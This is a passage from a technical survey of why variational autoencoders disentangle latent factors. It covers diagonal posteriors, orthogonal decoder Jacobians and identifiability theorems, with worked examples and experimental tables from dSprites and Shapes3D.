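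One test of this order used a decoder that received the true factors of dSprites instead of learned codes. Each factor had its own learned scale and noise, and training kept the total KL near a target that rose from 0.5 to 25 nats.

| Total KL | What the reconstructions captured |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | Position |
| 7.3 nats | Position and scale |
| 15.4 nats | Position, scale and shape |
| 23.8 nats | Position, scale, shape and rotation |

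The decoder had the factors from the start, so the experiment shows the order in which they become worth encoding, but not that a VAE would find them on its own.

A diagonal posterior can encourage the encoder to give each factor its own coordinate. Suppose the best code needs a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 for position and 0.5 for size. The encoder can achieve this if position and size lie along the axes, because a diagonal posterior can have a different width on each coordinate. If they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the noise on each coordinate disturbs both factors, so the encoder can't encode one more precisely than the other.

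Burgess and colleagues also trained an ordinary VAE and a beta-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread position over four latent coordinates, while the beta-VAE used two. In the ordinary VAE, a small latent step usually moved the spot slightly, but in some places it made the spot jump, and pictures near these places could contain two spots. The beta-VAE showed no such jumps. This agrees with the earlier argument that overlapping posteriors favour similar codes for similar pictures, although the experiment compared only one model of each kind.

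A high fixed β blurs the reconstructions, so Burgess and colleagues replaced it with a schedule. Their objective is

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL − C|,

with γ = 1,000. The target C rises from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps for dSprites, and to 50 nats for CelebA. The absolute value penalises a KL term below the target as well as one above it. On a coloured version of dSprites, the traversals showed separate coordinates for the two positions, size, shape and rotation, three more for colour, and two that did nothing. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The evidence for disentanglement here consists of traversals, without a score.

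### What a rotated code costs

For a linear decoder, we can calculate the effect of the diagonal posterior exactly. If the data have variances 9 and 4 along two principal directions, the decoder variance s² is 1, and β = 1, then the best squared weights are 8 and 3, as in the earlier linear example. The best posterior's precision matrix, which is the inverse of its covariance, is I + JᵀJ/β. When each latent coordinate controls one principal direction, this matrix is diagonal, with entries 9 and 4, so a diagonal posterior can match it exactly.

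Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation. Both diagonal entries become 6.5 and the off-diagonal entries become 2.5. A diagonal posterior has no way to represent the 2.5, and the best it can do is a precision of 6.5 on each coordinate. Compared with the unrotated code, the objective worsens by

(β/2) log(product of the diagonal entries / determinant) = ½ log(42.25/36),

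which is about 0.08 nats per data point. A tilt of only 10 degrees costs 0.01 nats.

At β = 2 the squared weights fall to 7 and 2, and the unrotated precisions to 4.5 and 2. The ratio inside the logarithm is the same as before, but the factor in front has doubled, so the cost is about 0.16 units of the objective. For any β below the smaller variance, the cost of a 45-degree rotation is

(β/2) log[ ((v₁ + v₂)/2)² / (v₁v₂) ],

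where v₁ and v₂ are the two variances.

| Variances | Cost at β = 1 | Cost at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 8 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 9 and 4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 9 and 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Raising β therefore increases the penalty for rotating the latent axes away from the principal directions, relative to reconstruction, as long as both coordinates stay active. With variances 9 and 4, this penalty reaches 0.32 at β = 4, where the weaker direction drops out of the code. It then falls to 0.12 at β = 6 and to zero at β = 9, where the stronger direction drops out too.

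The preferred axes are directions of variance, which need not be meaningful. Suppose the data are pictures of a blurred spot whose size and brightness vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The effects of size and brightness on the picture overlap, because enlarging the spot and brightening it both add light to some of the same pixels. If each effect has a squared length of 5.5, their dot product is 2.5, and the pixel noise has a variance of 1, then the principal directions are the sum and the difference of the two effects, with variances of 9 and 4. Each direction therefore mixes size and brightness.

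A code with one coordinate for size and one for brightness now has the same precision matrix as the rotated code above, with 6.5 on the diagonal and 2.5 off it, so it loses 0.08 nats even though its coordinates are the meaningful ones. The model does better with one coordinate for "more light" and another for the contrast between size and brightness, and raising β to 2 doubles this second code's advantage.

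### Orthogonal columns in a nonlinear decoder

Rolínek and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear decoders by looking at a small region around each code. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Early in training, the latent coordinates of a VAE usually divide into two groups. Active coordinates have posteriors much narrower than the prior, while passive ones contain only noise, which the decoder ignores. For an active coordinate, the part of the KL term that depends on the width is then almost exactly −log σⱼ.
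2. The squared reconstruction error splits into the error at the posterior mean and the extra error from the sampling noise. To first order, the extra error is the sum of ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ², where cⱼ is column j of the decoder Jacobian, the change in the picture per unit of coordinate j.
3. Holding the KL term fixed also fixes the product of the σⱼ. The extra error is lowest when ‖cⱼ‖σⱼ is the same for all active coordinates, which agrees with the earlier relation between stretch and posterior width. The error that remains grows with the product of the column lengths.
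4. Rotating the latent space changes the columns but not the volume of the small box they span. For a given volume, the product of the edge lengths is smallest when the edges are perpendicular. The best rotation therefore gives the Jacobian orthogonal columns.

If the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J are orthogonal, the pullback metric JᵀJ is diagonal. If the decoder also stretches each latent axis by a different amount, the axes coincide with the local principal directions, along which it stretches most and least. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) describes this as separating factors by how much reconstruction variance they cause. Moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size get different axes.

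The proof optimises the rotation separately at every data point, with the error at the posterior means held fixed. A real decoder uses the same weights for all data points, so it may not be able to produce all these rotations at once. β affects whether the assumptions hold, although it does not appear in the result. In the experiments, a very small β made the orthogonalising effect negligible, and a very large one left fewer active coordinates than factors.

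To test whether the diagonal posterior is responsible, Rolínek and colleagues trained a beta-VAE whose posteriors could have any covariance. They measured how far the decoder's local principal directions were from the latent axes, with zero meaning perfect alignment, and computed a disentanglement score that adapts MIG to continuous factors. These are the averages for dSprites:

| Model | Distance from alignment | Disentanglement score |
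|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| Beta-VAE with full covariance | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Untrained random decoder | 1.86 | |

The full-covariance model kept the KL penalty but lost most of the alignment, which is strong evidence that the penalty alone does not determine the axes. But even ordinary VAEs were far from fully aligned. On MNIST, the distance was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 with full covariance and 2.11 for a random decoder.

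The diagonal posterior also matters when comparing VAEs with autoencoders that only push the aggregate posterior towards the prior and do not restrict individual posteriors in this way. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) point out in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* that the factors in these models may not lie along the latent axes, although most disentanglement scores assume they do.

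### Factors with equal variance

If two factors have equal variance, a linear model's training objective does not favour one rotation over another. Rolínek and colleagues confirmed this with points spread evenly over a square or a rectangle and embedded in three dimensions. For a square, the linear beta-VAE found a different rotation on each restart, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as long, a variance ratio of 2.25. A modest difference in variance can therefore be enough to align the axes with the factors in a simple linear model, even though the wrong rotation seems to increase the loss only slightly.

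Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites seem to be a pair of this kind. Burgess and colleagues found that the two shared the available nats equally in the experiment with given factors. The separate coordinates for them in Higgins and colleagues' model therefore need another explanation.

The square frame may help align the latent axes with horizontal and vertical position. If positions are spread evenly over a square, a decoder that maps one Gaussian coordinate to horizontal position and another to vertical position must stretch the latent space more in the middle of each range than near the edges. At a code of (1.5, 0), near the right edge and halfway up, the vertical stretch is about three times the horizontal one. Rotating the axes increases the loss there, but not at the centre. A linear decoder stretches the space equally everywhere, so the shape of the frame doesn't favour particular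 axes in this way.

### Small changes to the pictures that undo the alignment

If the axes follow variance, a small change in the local variance of the pictures should spoil a disentangled code, even if the factors stay the same. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, built data sets to test this. They trained several beta-VAEs on the original pictures and picked those with the most and the least disentangled codes. Another network then learned to add a faint pattern to each picture that depended on the picture's factors. The pattern made the pictures easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder from the disentangled one. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed no pixel value by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D.

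They then trained new models on the original pictures, the altered pictures, and pictures with random noise of the same maximum size. The comparison included FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise dependence between coordinates, and SlowVAE, which assumes that factors change sparsely over time. It also included one method that is not a VAE, permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which relies on how pictures follow one another in time. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

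| Model | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, every VAE lost more than half its score on the altered pictures, while random noise did not lower the scores. The beta-VAE's score fell almost to 0.06, the score of an ordinary autoencoder. PCL kept its score, so the altered pictures still contained the information needed to separate the factors. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because random noise alone accounted for more than half of the beta-VAE's loss and lowered FactorVAE's score more than the targeted pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues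 explain that dSprites pictures vary little, so noise hides the effects of minor factors such as orientation.

MIG may also exaggerate the damage. The beta-VAE's DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D fell from 0.73 to 0.43, a smaller drop, and random noise alone lowered it to 0.56. Entangled models trained on the original pictures tended to mix wall colour and viewing angle in a plane of two latent coordinates, where the direction from the centre gave the colour and the distance from it gave the viewing angle. MIG penalises this arrangement heavily, as it does the colour wheel described earlier.

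Increasing β and the corresponding weights in the other models restored some of the lost disentanglement on the altered pictures, but only once the models had fewer active coordinates than factors. Such models can't represent all the factors properly, so Zietlow and colleagues excluded them.

Zietlow and colleagues designed the alterations to stop the latent axes from lining up with the true factors, which required knowing those factors. The results show that success on the original data sets depends on a convenient match between factors and local variance. They leave open how often other data have a similar match.

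### Better approximations and an exact formula

Rolínek and colleagues' proof treats the decoder as linear over the width of a posterior. In *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?* (2024), Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla replace this local linear map with a linear map followed by a nonlinear function. They prove that training favours orthogonal columns in the linear part. Their approximation had a lower error than Rolínek's in all twelve combinations of model and data set they tried, though often by only a few per cent. For a beta-VAE on dSprites, for example, the error fell from 0.524 to 0.491.

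Orthogonal columns in the linear part also don't guarantee that the coordinates change the final picture in perpendicular directions, because the nonlinear function is applied afterwards. Bhowal and colleagues say that the precise alignment of the latent space is still an open question. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, objects that there is no unique way to split a function into a linear and a nonlinear part.

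Allen starts instead from an exact formula for the best Gaussian posterior. With a Gaussian decoder of variance s², its covariance Σ satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) E[JᵀJ − (x − f(z))ᵀH],

where H contains the decoder's second derivatives and E averages over codes from the posterior. For a linear decoder, H is zero and the formula reduces to the precision matrix used above. A diagonal posterior can satisfy the formula only if the average on the right is also diagonal, so training favours decoders for which it is.

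This still leaves a gap, because off-diagonal entries can cancel between different codes, or between the two terms, without JᵀJ being diagonal at any particular code. Allen's proof that diagonal posteriors lead to disentanglement assumes that no such cancellation occurs, and Allen suggests that this kind of gap may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently. Allen also reports errors in a 2022 proof by Reizinger and colleagues, which linked the ELBO to orthogonal columns when the decoder has almost no noise. One step uses an inequality that has simple numerical counterexamples.

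The formula suggests that β also plays a role, because a higher β widens the posteriors, so each average covers a larger region of latent space and neighbouring regions overlap more. Allen tested this on dSprites with ten latent coordinates, averaging over five runs. With diagonal posteriors, MIG and the diagonality of the decoder's derivatives both broadly rose with β. With full posteriors, neither measure showed a clear trend. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. Keeping β at 0.001 throughout also gave sharp reconstructions, but disentanglement was poor. The decreasing schedule resembles that of Burgess and colleagues, which also starts with a tight limit on information and then relaxes it.

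### When orthogonal columns determine the axes

Orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian do not single out one set of axes. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give the example of a ball on a field. One code might describe its position by horizontal and vertical coordinates, and another by distance and angle from a fixed point. The Jacobians of both decoders have orthogonal columns everywhere.

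Allen rules out the second code by also requiring that the stretch along each coordinate not depend on the other coordinates. Distance and angle fail this condition because the same change of angle moves a distant ball further than a near one. Allen proves that a decoder meets both conditions almost everywhere if and only if each coordinate controls its own statistically independent component of the decoder's mean output. If the process that generated the data also meets both conditions, a VAE that meets them and reproduces the data distribution will recover the same components, apart from their order and signs. The theorem does not cover ties such as the two equal variances above.

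Simon and colleagues add a different condition, which limits how the perpendicular directions may turn when several factors change together. They prove that the data then determine independent factors up to their order and a rescaling of each, if at most one factor is Gaussian. A second result covers dependent factors, if every combination of factor values can occur. In their experiments, invertible networks trained with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns reliably recovered the true factors. These results are compatible with the theorem that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, the subject of the next section, because that theorem concerns learning without such assumptions, though Simon and colleagues present their results as a challenge to it.

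These proofs help someone name an axis to the extent that the factors of interest have perpendicular effects. The size and brightness of the blurred spot do not, so the theorems don't guarantee that they will be recovered. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of what makes something a separate concept. By that definition, size and brightness would not count as separate concepts here, although most people would say they are.

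*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) notes that research on this explanation has relied almost exclusively on synthetic benchmarks. Allen's comparison on CelebA, which contains natural images, is an exception. At β = 4, traversals of a VAE with diagonal posteriors separated background shade, head orientation and lighting more clearly than those of a model with full posteriors, and reconstruction quality was similar. This comparison relies on visual inspection because CelebA has no complete list of true factors.

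Scientific data often contain distinct classes as well as continuous factors, so an axis may separate classes without representing any one physical property. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, studies a simplified VAE in which each class has a single typical example. In this model, the shape of the posteriors influences where each class's region lies and can align these regions with the latent axes, but Kalinin warns that this alignment alone does not separate the physical factors. For instance, if two kinds of crystal differ in both composition and grain size, moving along an axis from one kind to the other will change both.

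## Why unlabelled data do not determine the latent variables

Allen and Simon and colleagues could prove that the data determine the axes only after assuming something about how each factor changes the picture. Without such an assumption, two models can generate the same pictures with the same probabilities from codes that mean different things, and we can't tell them apart by collecting more pictures.

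### What "identifiable" means

Let θ stand for everything that defines a generative model, here the decoder and the prior. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call a model identifiable if, for any two settings θ and θ′,

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for all x implies θ = θ′.

In other words, no two settings produce the same distribution of data. Most readers of a latent space don't need a condition this strict, because a size coordinate is just as useful if it comes third instead of first, or if it runs from large to small. Theorems therefore usually establish identifiability "up to" some set of changes. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* gives the example of probabilistic PCA, a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, whose latent variables are identifiable up to a rotation. The data determine the distances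 between codes but not the axes.

Successful training brings p_θ(x) close to the distribution of the data. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that this alone guarantees nothing about the model's posteriors, which are what people plot. *Identifying Metric Structures* gives the example of two models trained separately on gene-expression data. Similar clusters of cells appeared in both, but their relative positions differed, and the average distances between cell types changed considerably.

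### Two models that generate the same pictures

Locatello and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be as bad as possible for someone who wants to name the axes. Suppose that z has at least two coordinates, and that they are independent, with a density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the set of possible codes onto itself, with these two properties:

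- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u, so the new code f(z) has the same distribution as the old one.
- ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere, so every new coordinate responds to every old one.

The proof uses the construction described earlier for mixing two independent factors, which can be written as

f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))).

Here g converts coordinates to percentiles, h converts percentiles to standard Gaussian values, and A is an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, which rotates these values, possibly with a reflection. The new coordinates are still independent because rotating or reflecting a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged. One way to get a suitable matrix is A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v has length 1. Locatello and colleagues set the first entry of v to √α, for any α between 0 and 0.5, and make the other entries equal. Each α gives a different f.

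Suppose the true process draws a disc. Its size is uniformly distributed between 10 and 30 pixels, and its horizontal position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, independently of size. The table shows the result of each step for three pictures, with a rotation of 30 degrees.

| Step | Small, centred | Large, centred | Large, to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 14, 50 | 26, 50 | 26, 80 |
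| Percentiles | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Gaussian values | −0.84, 0 | 0.84, 0 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| After rotation | −0.73, −0.42 | 0.73, 0.42 | 0.31, 1.15 |
| New percentiles | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.77, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.87 |
| New code | 14.7, 33.7 | 25.3, 66.3 | 22.4, 87.5 |

The small and large centred discs differ only in size, but their second new coordinates are 33.7 and 66.3. Moving the large disc to the right changes only its position, but its first new coordinate falls from 25.3 to 22.4. Over all pictures, the new coordinates are still independent and evenly spread, the first between 10 and 30 and the second between 0 and 100.

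The rival model's decoder first applies f⁻¹ to the new code and then draws the disc as before. Given (25.3, 66.3), it draws a disc of size 26 at position 50. If the rival model samples its codes from the prior, f⁻¹ turns them into sizes and positions with exactly the original distribution, so both models generate every picture with the same probability. Their likelihoods are therefore equal on any data set, however large.

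Suppose a method that learns only from pictures correctly finds size and position. If the rival process had produced the data, the true factors would have been the new coordinates, but the method would have received the same distribution of pictures and returned the same code. That code would mix the true factors, so no such method can be right in both cases.

The distribution of the pictures does not favour size and position over the new coordinates, although most people would reasonably call size and position the more natural description. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs an inductive bias in the model, so that training favours some codes over others, and another in the data, so that the favoured code is the true one. They add that real data may have enough structure for this to work in practice.

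Simon and colleagues observed this ambiguity in normalizing flows. These are invertible networks that turn simple noise into data and can compute the likelihood exactly. They trained flows on artificial data with three, six or nine known factors. Flows without a constraint on the decoder matched the data distribution well but consistently failed to recover the factors.

### The older result on independent component analysis

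Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from observed mixtures. This is usually possible if the mixing is linear. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that the data cannot identify a rotation of Gaussian factors, but that non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity. For example, two independent factors spread evenly over the same range fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are dependent because a point near the left corner must be close to the middle vertically.

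Nonlinear mixing removes this advantage. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; full journal version 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and they constructed families of them.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes how any two variables x₁ and x₂ can be combined into a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. For example, let x₁ be a person's height, x₂ their weight, and g their weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is evenly spread between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and together with height it determines the person's weight. Height therefore qualifies as an independent component. But weight also qualifies if it is paired with the height percentile among people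 of the same weight, so independence alone would allow either variable to count as a source.

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues adds an explicit construction of two codes in which every coordinate of one mixes every coordinate of the other. The basic limit still holds, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) calls it well known that independence and noise-free mixing are not enough for any meaningful guarantee.

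### What the theorem assumes

The argument has three premises, and each one limits what it covers.

1. **The prior has independent coordinates with a density.** This excludes discrete factors, such as the choice between a square, an ellipse and a heart, because three values can't be converted one to one into a continuous Gaussian. It also excludes correlated priors, but Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for those, and Kumar and Poole supply one. They replace each coordinate's percentile with its percentile given the earlier coordinates, as in the example of height and weight. Allowing correlations therefore doesn't solve the problem.
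2. **The decoder can be any function.** The rival decoder has to undo the mixing before it draws the picture. If the model allows only linear decoders and the factors are evenly spread, the rival drops out, because f is nonlinear. If the factors are Gaussian, f is a plain rotation, and a linear decoder can undo it.
3. **The data are separate pictures without labels.** This excludes class labels, pairs of pictures known to share a factor, and the order of frames in a video. For example, two discs of size 26 at positions 50 and 80 have the same first coordinate in the original code but 25.3 and 22.4 in the rival code. Knowing that the discs have the same size would count against the rival.

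### The training objective can break the tie

The theorem compares models by their likelihood, but a VAE maximises the ELBO, which also depends on the encoder. Kumar and Poole argue that this difference can make the solution unique. Mixing the latent variables while preserving the prior leaves the likelihood unchanged, but it mixes the true posterior of every picture. If the encoder can mix its own posteriors in the same way, the ELBO is unchanged too. An encoder restricted to diagonal posteriors usually can't, so its approximation gets worse and the ELBO falls.

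They prove a general version for any β. Every mixed copy of the optimal model has a lower objective than the optimal model itself if mixing always takes a posterior out of the family that the encoder can use, and if the optimal decoder has a single best posterior even when the mixed ones are allowed too.

With a standard Gaussian prior, the other steps of the construction cancel and f is a rotation. As the linear example in the previous section showed, such a rotation worsens the objective when the variances differ. The two models then have the same likelihood but different values of the training objective.

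Mathieu and colleagues make a related objection to the theorem. Overlapping posteriors favour similar codes for similar pictures, so training favours smooth codes over complicated ones with the same likelihood. For example, turning every code about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin preserves a standard Gaussian prior, but it bends a wide Gaussian posterior into a shape that no Gaussian matches. The objection does not apply to the case described earlier, a plain rotation with a standard Gaussian prior and unrestricted Gaussian posteriors.

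A prior that changes under rotation removes this exception. On dSprites, Mathieu and colleagues tried Gaussian priors with unequal variances and priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The unequal Gaussian priors gave better FactorVAE scores than the standard one at the same reconstruction loss. The heavier-tailed priors also improved the score but made reconstruction slightly worse. These comparisons use averages over 100 networks, and individual scores varied widely.

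Kumar and Poole tested uniqueness on artificial data with two latent variables. They generated 4,000 points from

x = ν(Wz) + ε,

where z is a standard Gaussian, the columns of the matrix W have lengths 2 and 1, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.05. The function ν was either the identity or one of three common nonlinear functions. For each choice they trained 420 VAEs whose decoders had the same form as the true process, for between 500 and 100,000 steps, so that some runs ended far from the optimum. They then measured the rotation between the true latent variables and the posterior means, ignoring swaps and reflections of the axes.

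With diagonal posteriors, the runs converged on a single solution as the ELBO increased. Gradient descent can favour some axes on its own. Kumar and Poole noticed this effect and built random rotations into the encoder's parameters to remove it. The experiment therefore supports their explanation, although its networks were far simpler than an image model and already had the correct form.

In experiments on images, Simon and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior of a beta-VAE with a normalizing flow, which can represent much more complicated distributions, and kept the rest of the model and the training procedure the same. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D. This agrees with the earlier full-covariance experiment by Rolínek and colleagues.

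### Why a unique optimum is not enough

Uniqueness fails in an ordinary VAE when two coordinates have equal posterior variances for every picture. A rotation that mixes independent coordinates can leave them independent only if they are Gaussian with equal variances, and VAE posteriors are already Gaussian. The usual diagonal Gaussian family therefore doesn't strictly meet the condition of Kumar and Poole's theorem, while independent non-Gaussian posteriors would. Near-ties, such as the variances of 9 and 8 in the linear example, are also a problem in practice, because a rotation then barely worsens the objective.

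The theorem also concerns the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement scores depended heavily on the random seed, and Kumar and Poole say their own result does not contradict this. They suggest three possible explanations, which they did not test: the runs may have stopped at different values of the objective, the data sets were finite, or the scores respond to changes that do not mix coordinates.

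Even if the optimum is unique and training reaches it every time, the learned axes can be wrong, as with the size and brightness of the blurred spot. In the linear version of Kumar and Poole's set-up, if the columns of W meet at 60 degrees, the optimal axes are about 17 degrees away from the true latent variables.

This limit applies to any training objective. The best VAE for a data set depends only on the distribution of the data, and Locatello and colleagues show that processes with different factors can produce the same distribution. An objective with a unique optimum gives the same axes for all of those processes, so the axes can't be right for every one. Kumar and Poole identified an inductive bias in the model, but the data must also suit that bias.

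### Assumptions that make latent variables identifiable

There are now many theorems about what one has to assume for the data to determine the latent variables. They differ in what they leave undetermined, which affects how one can interpret the latent space.

| Added assumption | Still undetermined | Axes fixed? | Straight-line distances fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observed variable that changes the prior enough | Order and scale of the coordinates | Yes | No |
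| A prior made of several Gaussians and an invertible piecewise linear decoder | Any affine map | No | No |
| Independent non-Gaussian factors and a decoder that preserves small distances | Order, sign and origin of the coordinates | Yes | Yes |
| A decoder with orthogonal Jacobian columns, plus conditions on the factors | Order and scale of the coordinates | Yes | No |
| Very many binary outputs, each depending on a weighted sum of the latent variables | Rotation | No | Yes |

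Where only "order and scale" remain open, the scale may be uneven. A size coordinate may therefore devote most of its length to small sizes, as in an earlier example, and still satisfy the theorem. (Geodesic distances need weaker assumptions, which a later section covers.)

The same data can provide evidence against such an assumption, if a model that imposes it fits badly, but can rarely confirm it. A good fit is weak evidence for the assumption because a less restricted model with mixed coordinates may fit equally well.

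#### An additional observed variable

Khemakhem and colleagues use a second observed variable, u, which doesn't have to be a label for any of the factors. It can be the time of a recording or a noisy class label, for example. The latent coordinates must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must change with u. The decoder must also be injective, meaning that different codes never give the same output.

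The extra variable helps because a rival model must now preserve the prior for every value of u. Suppose two latent coordinates both have a variance of 1 in January, but variances of 4 and 1 in July. A 45-degree rotation leaves the January distribution unchanged, but in July it gives the coordinates a correlation of 0.6, so the July data rule out the rotation.

In the simplest case, the true latent variables z* and the recovered ones z satisfy

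(T₁*(z₁*), …, Tₙ*(zₙ*)) = A (T₁(z₁), …, Tₙ(zₙ)),

where each T is a function of a single coordinate and A is an invertible matrix. If u shifts only the means of the coordinates, A can still mix them. If it changes more than the means, A usually just reorders them, and each recovered coordinate then corresponds to one true latent variable.

The conditions are demanding. For d Gaussian coordinates, u must take more than 2d different values, so a model with ten coordinates needs at least 21. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists further conditions for applying the theory to a trained VAE: an infinitely flexible generative model, a true posterior that the encoder can represent, infinite data, and training that reaches the global optimum. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) still describes auxiliary information as a central way to restore identifiability, and studies when the resulting structure carries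 over to attributes absent from the training data.

#### Mixture priors and piecewise linear decoders

In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022), Kivva and colleagues do not use the observed variable. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, and they don't need to know which Gaussian produced each data point or how many Gaussians there are. The decoder is an invertible network with ReLU activations, so it is linear on each of many regions. Within a region it turns Gaussians into other Gaussians, which leaves a pattern in the data that any other model of the same data must reproduce.

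The basic result of Kivva and colleagues fixes the latent variables up to an affine map, z′ = Mz + c, with an invertible matrix M. Such a map preserves straight lines and midpoints, so one can still tell whether one code lies halfway between two others. But it can rotate, shear and stretch the space. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) warns that this kind of identifiability does not imply meaningful axes or a preferred coordinate system. Kivva and colleagues need further assumptions to reduce the ambiguity to the order, scale and origin of the coordinates.

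Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, no longer requires the decoder to be continuous or injective. For example, the decoder h(z) = |z| gives the same output for 2 and −2, so no method can recover the original code from that output, but the data may still determine the decoder. Wu's proof uses three conditions:

- No affine map other than the identity turns the mixture of Gaussians into itself. A single Gaussian fails this condition because of its rotations.
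- Each linear piece of the decoder has a boundary, visible in the data, where that piece alone starts or stops contributing.
- No two combinations of a Gaussian and a linear piece produce the same Gaussian in the data.

Under these conditions, the data determine the latent distribution and the decoder up to one shared affine map. If the coordinates are also independent within each Gaussian, in both the true process and the fitted model, only their order, scale and origin remain undetermined. Two Gaussians are generally enough to meet the first condition. The theorem assumes that the latent space has as many dimensions as the data and that the data distribution is known exactly, so it doesn't directly apply to a VAE that compresses thousands of pixels into ten numbers.

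#### Decoders that preserve distances or have orthogonal columns

Restricting the decoder's geometry can also rule out alternative latent variables that fit the data equally well. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian and that the decoder preserves small distances, as rolling up a sheet of paper without stretching it does. If two such decoders produce the same data, the map between their latent spaces also preserves distances, so it can only rotate, reflect or shift the latent variables. The nonlinear problem then becomes a linear one, and rotations that mix the factors are ruled out because the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

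In experiments on many surfaces, a method that explicitly searched for distance-preserving, non-Gaussian codes consistently found the correct factors, while ordinary deep autoencoders did not. The autoencoders did better when Horan and colleagues encouraged them to preserve small distances. But preserving small distances is a strong assumption for pictures, because a decoder that must produce well-separated clusters from a single Gaussian has to stretch some regions far more than others.

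If the columns of the Jacobian only have to be orthogonal, the mapping can stretch some directions more than others. Gresele and colleagues proposed this condition in 2021 as a form of independence between the factors' effects, and showed that it rules out some of the false solutions of nonlinear ICA. *Embrace the Gap* (2022), by Reizinger and colleagues, connected the condition to VAE training in the proof that Allen later criticised.

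Orthogonality alone is not enough. Simon and colleagues point out that a decoder that copies its code to the output has orthogonal columns whatever the data are, yet its latent variables explain nothing. Their theorems therefore also require the conditions on the factors given earlier. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated but can still occur in every combination, because a heated room can be high in the mountains. Some of these combinations might never occur in a collection of outdoor measurements.

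#### Many binary outputs

*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (November 2026) places almost no restrictions on the prior. It covers models of binary data whose decoder computes a weighted sum of the latent variables for each output and converts it into a probability. Under certain regularity conditions, any two such models with the same data distribution have nearly the same decoder after a suitable rotation of the latent space. Within any bounded region, the remaining difference is at most a constant times exp(−c(log p)²), where p is the number of outputs and c is a positive constant, so it approaches zero as p grows. Researchers could compare latent distances in such a model, but its axes would still be arbitrary. The decoder is also much simpler than the multilayer networks that most VAEs use for images.

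## How much results vary with random seed, beta and data set

The proofs in the last two sections concern the best possible model, but people interpret a latent space that a single training run produced. Only experiments can show how often training leads to meaningful axes and whether a higher β makes this more likely, and the first experiments gave very encouraging results.

### Early comparisons on faces, chairs and sprites

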